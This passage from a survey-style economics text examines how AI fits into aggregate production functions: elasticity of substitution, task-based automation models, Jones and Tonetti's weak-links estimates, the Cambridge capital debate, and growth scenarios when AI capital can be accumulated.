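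Klump and colleagues assumed that each input's efficiency changes smoothly over time, at a rate that may rise or fall, and estimated the normalised function together with the equations for income shares. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested such joint estimation on simulated data and found conditions under which it recovers both σ and the bias. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, applied the method of Klump and colleagues to real data, the Canadian accounts for 1961–2012, which a single agency had compiled on consistent definitions. But they found several solutions that fitted well and could not determine either σ or the biases. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for AI, whose efficiency can jump when a model is released.

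The problem remains when a third input is added. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) estimates substitution between capital, labour and energy. The error term in its equations includes the unobserved efficiencies, which are probably correlated with the quantities that firms use. Ignoring this correlation makes the estimated σ too high, whether the true value is above or below 1. The paper addresses this by allowing each sector in each country its own curved trend. AI is a similar third input, but the data on it cover a much shorter period.

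The other solution is to use prices that differ for reasons unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval do this with data on individual American factories. They find a σ of about 0.5 between capital and labour within a factory. For manufacturing as a whole it is higher, about 0.7, because higher wages also shift sales towards factories that use less labour. AI services cost much the same everywhere but wages vary, so the price of AI relative to labour differs from place to place. But places with high wages may also have the jobs that AI does best, in which case the price differences would be related to technology.

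Engineers can measure the compute an AI model needs for a fixed task, an advantage economists never had with older machines such as lathes. An independent figure for E_A would still not show which row of the table is right, even though efficiency rises only in the middle row, because the table's E_A also absorbs changes in the range of tasks AI performs. At σ = 0.5, doubling β, the weight on AI, has the same effect on output and income shares as halving E_A. The apparent collapse of efficiency in the first row could therefore be the result of AI becoming more efficient while taking over many more tasks. Ruling that out would take a measure of β as good as the measure of E_A.

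## From tasks and firms to an economy-wide function

To explain the weight on AI in an aggregate production function, economists start with the tasks that make up production and add them up.

### Adding up tasks

Number the tasks along a line from 0 to 1, and let X(i) be the amount of task i that people or machines complete. If the tasks combine with a constant elasticity σ, output is

Y = [∫ X(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

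where the integral sums over all the tasks. AI does the fraction β of them and people do the rest. One unit of AI input completes one unit of an automated task, and one hour of labour completes one unit of any other task. Extra work on a single task brings diminishing returns, so the economy produces most when it spreads each input evenly. Each automated task then gets M/β units of AI and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) hours:

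Y = [β · (M/β)^ρ + (1 − β) · (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in β gives

Y = [β^(1−ρ) · M^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive this function with capital in place of M. Tadepalli's function for AI research has the same form, since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ. A third group of tasks, done by conventional machines, would add a third term, with the same σ for every pair of inputs. In this derivation, σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It does not measure how easily AI can replace a person within a task, where the two are perfect substitutes.

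Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998 with σ = 1. The function is then Cobb–Douglas, and the exponent on machines is the combined weight of the automated tasks. In Zeira's model automation raises both the growth rate and the machines' share of income, yet for most of the twentieth century the American figures for both were fairly stable. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo dealt with this by letting research invent new tasks while it automates old ones. Aghion and colleagues keep a fixed list of tasks and set σ below 1, which makes two forces pull against each other. The ratio of AI's income to labour's is

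[β/(1 − β)]^(1−ρ) · (M/L)^ρ

When ρ is negative, a rise in β increases AI's share and a rise in M reduces it. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows steadily and people end up doing almost none of the tasks, but the machines' share of income levels off at about a third because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. William Baumol described the same effect, known as "cost disease", in 1967 for industries whose productivity grows slowly.

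Automation therefore changes the weights, while cheaper AI leads firms to use more M. The table shows the two changes separately and together, with σ = 0.5 and 100 hours of labour.

| AI input M | Automated share β | Output | Hourly wage | AI's income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 125 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 147 | 1.38 | 6% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 192 | 1.33 | 31% |

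### Imposed and chosen automation

Doubling β while M stays at 25 lowers output from 125 to 100. Aghion and colleagues give the condition in a footnote: a rise in β increases output only if

M/β > L/(1 − β)

so that each automated task gets more AI than each remaining task gets labour. In the first row both quantities are 125, and any further automation spreads AI too thinly. Prices carry the same information. With β at 0.4 and M at 25, a unit of AI costs 2.56 and an hour of labour costs 0.36, although the two do the same amount of work. Firms would hand tasks back to people until the prices met, which happens at β = 0.2, with output at 125 again.

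Better AI widens the range of tasks that firms can automate, and firms choose a β within that range. Having more options cannot make the best one worse, so a wider range never lowers output in an efficient economy. If AI becomes able to do 40 per cent of tasks, firms with 25 units of it change nothing, while firms with 100 units use the whole range and raise output from 147 to 192.

Raising the weight on AI directly, as some economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland have done, shows what happens if AI has to do more tasks. Output can then fall, as it does below Edhan and Hellman's threshold. That result is correct, but the result that lets firms choose, which is also correct, is the relevant one for a new AI model that firms are free to ignore. The rule that this choice cannot lower output assumes that prices reflect what the inputs could produce elsewhere. If a payroll tax makes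 people cost a firm more than that, the firm may automate work that people would have done at a lower true cost.

When firms choose which tasks to give AI, σ between tasks no longer measures how easily AI can replace people across the economy. If firms could give AI any task, they would set β to M/(L + M), and the function would become Y = L + M. People and AI would then be perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole, even though σ between tasks is 0.5. An elasticity estimated from economy-wide data therefore reflects both σ between tasks and firms' freedom to reassign them. Wages can also fall when output rises. In the table, widening the range of AI tasks at M = 100 raises output by 31 per cent and lowers the wage by 4 per cent.

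### Weak links in the historical record

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a richer task function to ask how much American growth came from automation. Machines and people each have their own productivity in every task:

X(i) = E_K(i) · K(i) + E_H(i) · L(i)

K covers all machines, AI included. A firm gives task i to machines when they do it at least as cheaply as people, that is, when E_K(i)/r is at least as large as E_H(i)/w. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3, and a multiplier Z captures other sources of productivity, such as better products. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back output when σ is below 1.

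They base the value of 0.3 partly on a survey of published estimates of σ between capital and labour. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks, because firms can also substitute capital for labour by reassigning tasks. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. A falling share alongside such growth is hard to explain with σ above 1, whereas a rising share would have been as ambiguous as the recent rise in spending on AI.

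Adding up the tasks gives a CES function in K and L whose efficiency terms include the effect of automation. Between 1950 and 2023, the labour term grew by 2.3 per cent a year and the capital term shrank by 1.0 per cent a year. The capital term fell even though machines did not get worse, because automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks. Automation also raises the labour term by concentrating workers on fewer tasks.

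The moment of switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. Jones and Tonetti write this as

TFP growth = (growth of Z + growth of E_H) + s_K · (growth of E_K − growth of E_H)

where s_K is capital's income share and the growth rates of E_K and E_H are averages over tasks. To separate the terms they need the automated share β, which no statistical agency publishes. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has needed throughout the period and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. For private business, β rose from 0.33 in 1950 to 0.81 in 2023, and firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

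They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at chess, which people find hard, but badly at walking, which people find easy. With σ at 0.3, automation at this rate accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, of the yearly growth in the labour term. That leaves at most −0.1 points for Z and improvements in people, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce TFP growth of 1.2 per cent.

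| Sector | TFP growth, per year | Remaining tasks automated, per year | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
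| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last column shows a hypothetical case in which machines improve at their historical rate but firms automate no more tasks. In private business, capital's income share would have fallen from about a third in 1950 to almost zero, instead of rising to 42 per cent as it did, and most productivity growth would not have happened.

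These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called its estimates the "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people in private business would be 0.1 points a year, and ordinary progress could explain nearly all of TFP growth. For software the bound would be negative, so the method could no longer show that machines improved faster than people. The results also depend on the choice of σ. At σ = 0.1 the growth lost without new automation is at least 57 per cent, and at 0.5 it is 134 per cent, which means productivity would have fallen.

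### A slow acceleration

The static version of the weak-links argument needs only an income share and σ. If machines performed tasks that now earn a share s of income with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

which is the ceiling of the one-level CES function in another notation. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinite software would add 2 per cent to output at σ = 0.5 and 0.9 per cent at σ = 0.3. Cognitive work, taken as a third of GDP, would add about 19 per cent at σ = 0.3. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones's essay in that journal also gives 19 per cent, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula produces that figure when σ is 0.2.

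The calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If the cognitive workers, who earn half of labour income, moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain would be about 48 per cent instead of 19. This keeps σ at 0.3 and capital unchanged.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the path of growth. Spending on research produces ideas, ideas raise the productivity of machines quickly and of people slowly, and better machines lead firms to automate more tasks. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. New ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. In the simulation, the economy invests 20 per cent of output, its population grows by 1 per cent a year, and people's productivity in each task grows by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

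The model's growth forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, economic growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

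For each speed they also vary the end point: people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the slower speed the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. So for this century, how fast machines improve matters much more than whether the last few tasks can be automated.

In the case where the human share shrinks towards zero, the long-run outcome depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly output feeds back on itself through research and investment:

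Φ ≈ [growth of E_H + (automation rate)/(1 − σ)] / (initial growth of output)

If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ · n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The private-business version has a Φ of 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19 per cent, and the computer version has a Φ of 2.06. The 19 per cent should not be taken literally, because it would be 9 per cent with Φ at 0.90 and 49 per cent with Φ at 0.98, and nobody can measure automation rates precisely enough to distinguish these values.

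Even the nearer-term projections have changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 per cent in January and 13 per cent in March. By May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) projected that growth would reach 13 per cent by 2040 in the fast case, up from just under 10 per cent in an earlier draft.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human work, and that general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030. The algebra supports the first claim, since labour's term disappears when machines do every task. The second claim is about the path of β, which historical automation rates cannot settle because AI that learns across tasks may not follow them. But the post relies mostly on benchmarks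 of cognitive work and extends them to physical work. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom as examples of tasks that people will probably keep for decades. Bayesian Investor thinks machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth needs.

### Firms with fixed proportions

Jones and Tonetti treat each sector as if one firm allocated all the sector's tasks. Real firms have less freedom, because the steps in their work depend on one another. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps for every unit of output. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it, check the result and try again after a failure. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last.

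One of the paper's examples has three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time, and checking its work on the last step takes 4 units. If each step were assigned separately to minimize the person's time, AI would do only the last one, and the total would be 35.4 units. Giving AI all three steps as a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm automates the middle step even though AI usually fails at it, because interrupting the chain there would take more of the person's time than retrying.

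The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a firm has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good ones are next to each other, AI does both and total time falls from 28 units to about 24. If they alternate with the bad ones, the firm does not use AI at all. A single β, such as Jones and Tonetti's average over a list of tasks, cannot capture the effect of order, and two economies with the same list could get quite different gains.

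Once a firm has chosen an arrangement, each unit of output takes a fixed number of hours of manual work and of AI management, so the firm cannot substitute one for the other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* shows that, under additional assumptions, these firms' production functions nonetheless aggregate to a CES function for the economy, with AI management, manual labour and capital as its inputs.

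Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 how fixed proportions can turn into smooth substitution. Suppose that each firm needs a hours of labour and b units of AI per unit of output and has a limited capacity. At a wage w and an AI price q, both measured in units of output, a firm operates only if w·a + q·b is no more than 1. Now suppose that the total capacity of firms with requirements a and b is proportional to a^(u−1) · b^(v−1), where u and v are positive constants. Adding up the firms that operate gives

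Y = C · L^(u/(1+u+v)) · M^(v/(1+u+v))

with C a constant. If u is 2 and v is 1, labour earns half of output, AI suppliers earn a quarter, and the owners of the firms' capacity keep the remaining quarter. When the price of AI halves and the wage stays the same, firms that need a lot of AI start to operate. Output and employment double and AI use quadruples. AI per hour of labour has doubled, as in any Cobb–Douglas economy, although no firm has changed its proportions.

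In 1968 David Levhari worked out which distribution of firms would add up to a CES function. In both results the elasticity describes how firms differ from one another more than what any one firm can do. Oberfield and Raval similarly found a higher σ for American manufacturing as a whole than within a factory. This is a problem for forecasting with AI because, in the chaining model, one small improvement in AI can leave firms' arrangements as they are and the next can make them reorganise all at once. Each reorganisation changes the distribution of firms, and therefore the elasticity that an economist estimated earlier.

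### Objections to aggregate functions

Houthakker and Levhari got their results by choosing convenient distributions. Franklin Fisher asked how often an aggregate function exists in general. In the best-known case, every firm has constant returns, capital cannot move between firms, and labour moves to wherever it produces most. Total output can then be written as a function of total labour and a single measure of capital only if all firms have the same production function apart from a multiplier on capital. For example, a machine in one firm might always be equivalent to 1.3 machines in another, whatever the number of workers. Similarly, several kinds of worker can count as one input only if all firms hire them in the same proportions at given wages, which rules out specialisation.

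AI meets some of these conditions better than lathes do. Compute can move between firms within seconds, so measuring M in compute avoids the problem of machines stuck in place. But a call centre may run a small, cheap model while a laboratory runs a large one, and they fail the test of equal proportions for the same reason that hospitals and law firms do. John Hicks proved in 1939 that goods whose relative prices stay constant can be treated as a single good. This would justify a single M if the prices of all AI models fell in the same proportion, but not if a new release undercut only some of the others.

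The Cambridge debate of the 1950s and 1960s was about how to measure capital. Joan Robinson, in Cambridge, England, asked what units economists used for K. Machines differ, so economists usually add them up by value, but that value depends on the interest rate, which the production function was supposed to explain. Paul Samuelson, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, conceded the point in 1966 with an example of two methods of making champagne. One needs 7 units of labour two years before the sale. The other needs 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. The first is cheaper at interest rates below 50 per cent, the second between 50 and 100 per cent, and the first again above 100 per cent. Neither method is simply more capital-intensive, so a lower interest rate need not lead firms to use "more capital".

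Defenders replied that such cases seem to be rare in practice, and the interest rates in Samuelson's example are far from ordinary. Valuation is a more pressing problem for AI. If a free model appears that is as good as a proprietary one, the proprietary model's market value may collapse even though it does as much work as before. AI capital measured in dollars would then fall while output stayed the same. Measuring M as compute or work done avoids this problem but doesn't settle how to account for quality.

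Jesus Felipe and John McCombie object to the evidence for aggregate functions. National accounts define output so that it always equals the payments made for producing it:

Y = w·L + r·K

Taking growth rates gives

growth of Y = s_L · (growth of w + growth of L) + s_K · (growth of r + growth of K)

If the shares happen to be constant, this adds up over time to

Y = C · (w^s_L · r^s_K) · L^s_L · K^s_K

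which looks like a Cobb–Douglas function with the wage and the rental price where A should be. No assumption about technology went into it. If wages and rental prices follow a smooth trend, a regression will find a close fit with exponents equal to the income shares, even in an economy where firms merely add a fixed percentage to their labour costs. On Felipe and McCombie's argument, Cobb and Douglas's labour exponent would have matched labour's income share anyway.

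In 1971 Fisher simulated economies in which no aggregate production function existed, and found that a Cobb–Douglas function still predicted wages well whenever labour's share was roughly constant. In 1974 Anwar Shaikh invented data that spelled "HUMBUG" when plotted, and showed that Solow's method produced a good Cobb–Douglas fit from them. Solow answered that the same data fitted badly in an ordinary regression with a steady time trend. Felipe and McCombie accept this but reply that a more flexible trend would restore the fit. A good fit is therefore not quite automatic, but it is only weak evidence that an aggregate production function exists.

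Solow also said in 1966 that he never considered the aggregate function rigorously justifiable. He regarded it as a parable or a way of handling data, worth keeping as long as it gave good empirical results. That is a fair defence of using it, but good results are hard to recognise because the accounting identity can produce them too. A better defence would use evidence that the identity cannot produce, such as Oberfield and Raval's comparison of factories that face different wages.

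Including AI as an input adds a term, q·M, to the identity, and the same warning applies. If AI's share of income stayed near 5 per cent, a regression could return an exponent of 0.05 whether or not AI contributed to output in the way the equation implied. Since AI's share has been growing, such a regression may fit badly.

If markets are competitive and allocate inputs efficiently, economists can estimate the effect of a small increase in AI input without an aggregate production function. The percentage gain in output from one per cent more of every AI service equals AI's income share, however many firms there are and however varied their models. To estimate the effect of a tenfold increase, economists also have to know how that share changes along the way, which requires an aggregate function or a detailed model of firms.

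## Output growth when AI can be accumulated

Adding AI agents requires more chips, data centres and power, which the economy has to produce. If part of each year's output goes into building AI, the added AI raises output, and some of that increase can go into building still more AI. The number of workers can't be increased this way because it depends on births and migration. When economists let the AI input M grow through this kind of investment, their predictions for long-run growth differ widely depending on how easily AI replaces people.

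### Building AI out of output

Start from the additive form,

Y = K^α · (E_H·L + E_A·M)^(1−α)

and suppose that a unit of output can become either a unit of conventional capital or a unit of AI capital, which M now counts. Both kinds must pay the same return, as Heer and Irmen pointed out. Solving that condition for K and substituting it back gives

Y = r · [K + M + (E_H/E_A)·L], with r = α^α · (1−α)^(1−α) · E_A^(1−α)

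Here r is the yearly rental price of a unit of either kind of capital. Adding machines alone to a fixed workforce lowers r, because each machine has fewer people to run it. In this equation r does not depend on the amount of capital, because investors add artificial workers along with the machines.

Doubling K and M with the same number of people therefore nearly doubles output, and the approximation improves as the labour term becomes relatively small. If households invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, the long-run growth rate of output is

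s·r − δ

Neither population nor technical progress appears in it. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; final version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), Trammell and Korinek interpret the equivalent of r in their simplest model as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

Giving AI a small exponent of its own raises long-run growth only slightly. If total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1 per cent a year and capital's exponent is 0.35, output per person grows by 1.54 per cent a year in the long run. Letting the economy also accumulate an AI input with an exponent of 0.05 raises that to 1.67 per cent.

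Even in the additive form, growth does not take off as soon as AI is worth building. If α is 0.35 and conventional capital is worth three years' output, capital earns 0.35/3, or about 12 per cent a year, and firms start to build AI when AI earns the same. If households invest 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, s·r is only 2.3 per cent, which is too low to replace the capital that wears out. The table shows what happens as AI improves from that point, with people's efficiency and TFP unchanged.

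| E_A, relative to when firms first build AI | Rental price r | Long-run growth, investing 20% of output | Long-run growth, investing 40% | Long-run wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | none | none | unchanged |
| 3 | 24% | none | 4.5% | −32% |
| 10 | 52% | 5.4% | 16% | −55% |
| 30 | 106% | 16% | 38% | −70% |

At the lower investment rate, AI has to become about 3.2 times as efficient before accumulation alone sustains growth. That would take about ten months at the recent rate of price declines for cognitive tasks, but more than twenty years at the rate for industrial robots. The equation holds only if AI does both cognitive and physical work.

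In the wage column, better AI alone lowers wages, whereas a larger M leaves them unchanged once K has caught up. Better AI gives investors more work for each unit they spend on AI, so they build fewer machines per unit of work, and people have less equipment too. The wage is proportional to E_H · E_A^(−α), so with α at 0.35, people's efficiency has to grow at least 0.35 times as fast as AI's to keep wages from falling. Trammell and Korinek find a similar effect in a model with a separate all-robot sector, and call such technology "labor-depleting".

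In 2001, Robin Hanson worked out the economics of machines that can do every task. In Trammell and Korinek's version of his model, firms can start building such machines without any improvement in E_A. Growth in TFP raises the value of an hour's work, human or artificial, while a machine still costs the same amount of output, so building one eventually becomes profitable. In 2018, Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna combined robots with the observation that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live on capital. A 2016 report by the consulting firm Accenture, mentioned in the 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, called AI a new factor of production and forecast that it would double growth in developed countries by 2035.

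### Labour as the limit, and Uzawa's theorem

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, labour limits output however much AI is accumulated. In the illustrative economy, K and M together earn 0.40 of income. If σ is 0.5 for every pair of inputs and both K and M grow tenfold, output rises from 100 to 156. Further accumulation cannot raise it above 167.

Output per person can then keep growing only if people's efficiency, E_H, keeps growing. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that, in general, steady growth with constant factor shares requires labour-augmenting progress. Capital comes out of output, so it can grow as fast as output does. Hours of work cannot, so effective labour keeps pace with output only if people's efficiency rises. AI capital also comes out of output, so it behaves like K in the theorem and does not create another source of steady growth.

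The theorem also means a forecaster cannot assume that AI becomes steadily more efficient while growth and factor shares both stay constant, unless σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, AI's share shrinks and the economy goes back to growing with E_H. If σ is above 1, the combined share of K and M rises towards one. Growth then settles at a constant rate if E_A is constant, and keeps rising if E_A keeps rising.

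A σ above 1, which economists often treat as the point where growth takes off, makes growth possible without more people, but the economy also needs high saving or continuing improvements in AI. At σ = 2 in the illustrative economy, output per unit of K and M falls towards 16 per cent of its starting level as the two accumulate. If K and M are worth three years' output at the start and households invest 20 per cent of output, annual investment falls towards about 1 per cent of the stock, well below the 5 per cent that wears out each year.

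### Compute and labour as a sum

The additive form is an assumption in these calculations, whereas Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, derives it. The model starts with any production function that has constant returns to scale and combines many kinds of work. M is the economy's total compute. Restrepo adopts two premises:

- For every kind of work, some finite amount of compute, c, eventually does what a person does in an hour. Where the work is physical, computers control machines, and M becomes a bundle of compute and energy.
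- Compute grows without limit.

Work is a "bottleneck" if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows indefinitely. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. This might include the arts, hospitality and design.

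Suppose only people do some bottleneck task. The number of people is fixed, so as the rest of the economy grows, one more unit of their work becomes more and more valuable. Eventually it is worth more than the c units of compute that could produce it, and firms start to automate the task. AI therefore ends up doing some of every bottleneck task. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because leaving a bottleneck task entirely to people would make a growing economy depend on a fixed amount of essential work.

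Now measure work in compute. A task that receives some hours of labour and some compute has effective resources of c × hours + compute. Once every task uses compute, managers can offset any change in where people work by moving compute around, so only the total matters. With constant returns, output is proportional to that total:

Y = A · (M + the sum of c × hours over all workers)

A worker's compute-equivalent units come from the tasks with the highest c among those the worker can do, because people contribute most there. The result holds even when the tasks are strong complements or combine as Cobb–Douglas, but it depends on the first premise, under which people and compute are perfect substitutes within each task.

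Output then grows at the same rate as compute, wages settle at a constant level and labour's share tends to zero. Any supplementary work left to people adds only a bounded amount to output. On the estimates that Restrepo cites for brains and computers, replacing all eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the world's computing capacity. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled every ten months. At that pace, compute would match all human brains in roughly 14 years, or 19 years on the highest estimate for a brain. If replacing workers takes about as much compute as matching their brains, workers receive most income in the equation until then.

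The transition depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If AI's abilities are the constraint, a new model can suddenly automate a task, and pay drops immediately for workers who can't move to another task.

### Objections to the two premises

In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace all human work. People watch sport partly because the athletes are human, so no amount of compute can replace them. They add that Restrepo's growth result holds under a weaker premise. Output can grow without limit if AI can do some group of tasks that is sufficient for growth and the value of the remaining human tasks stays bounded. The result can therefore hold even if sport still needs human athletes, but the premise rules out by assumption the weak links that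 Jones and Tonetti worry about.

The assumption of constant returns has two weaknesses. First, scarce minerals may limit output even if compute replaces every worker. Second, Restrepo's function covers consumers' preferences as well as production, and people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If they spent a growing part of their income on services they want from other people, labour's share would not have to vanish.

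Thompson and colleagues are least convinced by the second premise. They report that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–13. Better algorithms can make up for this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithms raised the efficiency of language models 22,000-fold, compared with 45-fold for hardware. But algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too. Without progress in either hardware or algorithms, ten times the compute would cost ten times as much.

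They also argue that some domains need enormous amounts of compute, and cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best AI score in August 2025 was 16 per cent. Later models have scored far higher, so the example no longer holds. Their point about cost is stronger. One study of tasks that computer vision could already do estimated that employing people would stay cheaper for decades, even if the cost of the technology halved every year.

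Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and the reply's best suggestion is to explain it within the model. If the economy builds its compute out of output, the growth rate is again s·r − δ, which depends on what compute costs and how much people save. Thompson and colleagues think that if costs fall slowly, compute might settle at a finite level, as in the first row of the table above.

They also question the claim that total wages will be at least as high as before AI. Restrepo compares an economy with full automation to one with none, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from more of it. The claim also fails in the additive form, where wages fall as E_A rises. Workers who left the AI economy would also need machines and would have to pay the higher rental price.

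### The race between automation and saving

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, households build the capital that does automated tasks. As in other task models, labour stays scarce as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour. If automation goes beyond that point, people work on automated tasks too, output becomes A · (K + L), and the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital. Wages therefore depend on whether households accumulate capital as fast as automation creates uses for it.

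The wage can drop abruptly. In one example, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and σ between tasks is 0.2. The wage rises until firms have automated about 83 per cent of tasks, then falls by about 85 per cent by the time they have automated 91 per cent.

When firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the long-run result depends on how that fraction compares with the fastest rate at which capital can grow. With the paper's parameters, that rate is 18 per cent a year and σ is 0.5, which gives these cases:

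| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | What holds growth back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Automation |
| 9% | 18% | Both equally |
| 15% | 6% | Capital |
| Over 18% | None, after a fall | Capital |

The paper states that labour's share tends to one in cases like the third row. That seems to be a slip, since output there grows by 18 per cent a year and wages by 6, so the share must tend to zero.

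Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate of automation in American private business is 1.7 per cent a year, far below the turning point of 9 per cent. But that turning point assumes that households save 56 per cent of output in the long run. If they saved 30 per cent, capital could grow by 5 per cent a year and wage growth would peak at an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The paper assumes that capital loses a tenth of its value a year, so saving 20 per cent would only replace what wears out. Any constant rate of automation would then eventually outpace capital accumulation unless TFP rose, and the paper's main model leaves out TFP growth.

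The paper also simulates complete automation within 20 years and within 5. In both cases, output growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year, and wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the five-year case. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages also collapse in this simulation but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

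In these simulations the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. Trammell and Korinek explain that present data cannot support such a figure because economists see only the combined effect of the weight on labour and people's efficiency. Doubling the weight and adjusting efficiency to compensate would leave today's output and wages unchanged, but with σ at 0.5 before automation, it would quadruple the predicted wage after full automation. The prediction that wages rise at first is more robust, because at present automation has the same effect on output as making workers more efficient.

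### Land, energy and minerals

Neither chips nor the factories that make them are fixed in quantity, though both are scarce at the moment. Land, sunlight and mineral deposits are. Trammell and Korinek add such an input, with an exponent of 0.05, which is roughly the most that natural resources earn today:

Y = A · F(K, L)^0.95 · (land)^0.05

Capital (K) includes AI here. If AI easily replaces people, nearly every input except land can be accumulated, and the long-run growth rate of output becomes the growth rate of TFP (A) divided by land's exponent. With TFP growing by 1 per cent a year and a land exponent of 0.05, output grows by 20 per cent a year, against about 1.5 per cent without such AI. Land stops growth from accelerating for ever, and output would eventually stop growing if A did not grow. But a thousandfold increase in all other inputs lowers the return on capital by only 29 per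 cent.

Land has a modest effect because the Cobb–Douglas form fixes its share of income. If σ between land and everything else were 0.5, with the same starting share of 5 per cent, a thousandfold increase in everything else would raise output by a factor of 19.6, not 708, and output could never exceed 20 times its starting level. The present resource share is the same in both cases, so economists can't use it to determine which one applies. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of σ between energy and other inputs are often well below one over short periods but rise over longer ones. They doubt that resources will limit growth soon, because people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in low concentrations.

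Land matters more for wages than for output. When only AI and machines improve, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution σ between them and people is below 1 divided by land's share, a threshold of 20 here. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, wages fall towards zero. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* gives a fixed input an exponent of 0.10 and holds technology constant. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and people are no longer scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for them. The fixed input reduces the return on each further unit of capital, so saving cannot keep up with automation.

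### Paying for automation without workers' savings

Workers' savings finance part of today's investment, and automation may shrink the wages they come from. Edhan and Hellman therefore ask when the owners of capital and artificial labour can pay for further automation alone. They call this point "breakaway". It comes when

saving out of K's and M's income ≥ upkeep of K, M and the AI that assists people + the cost of raising β

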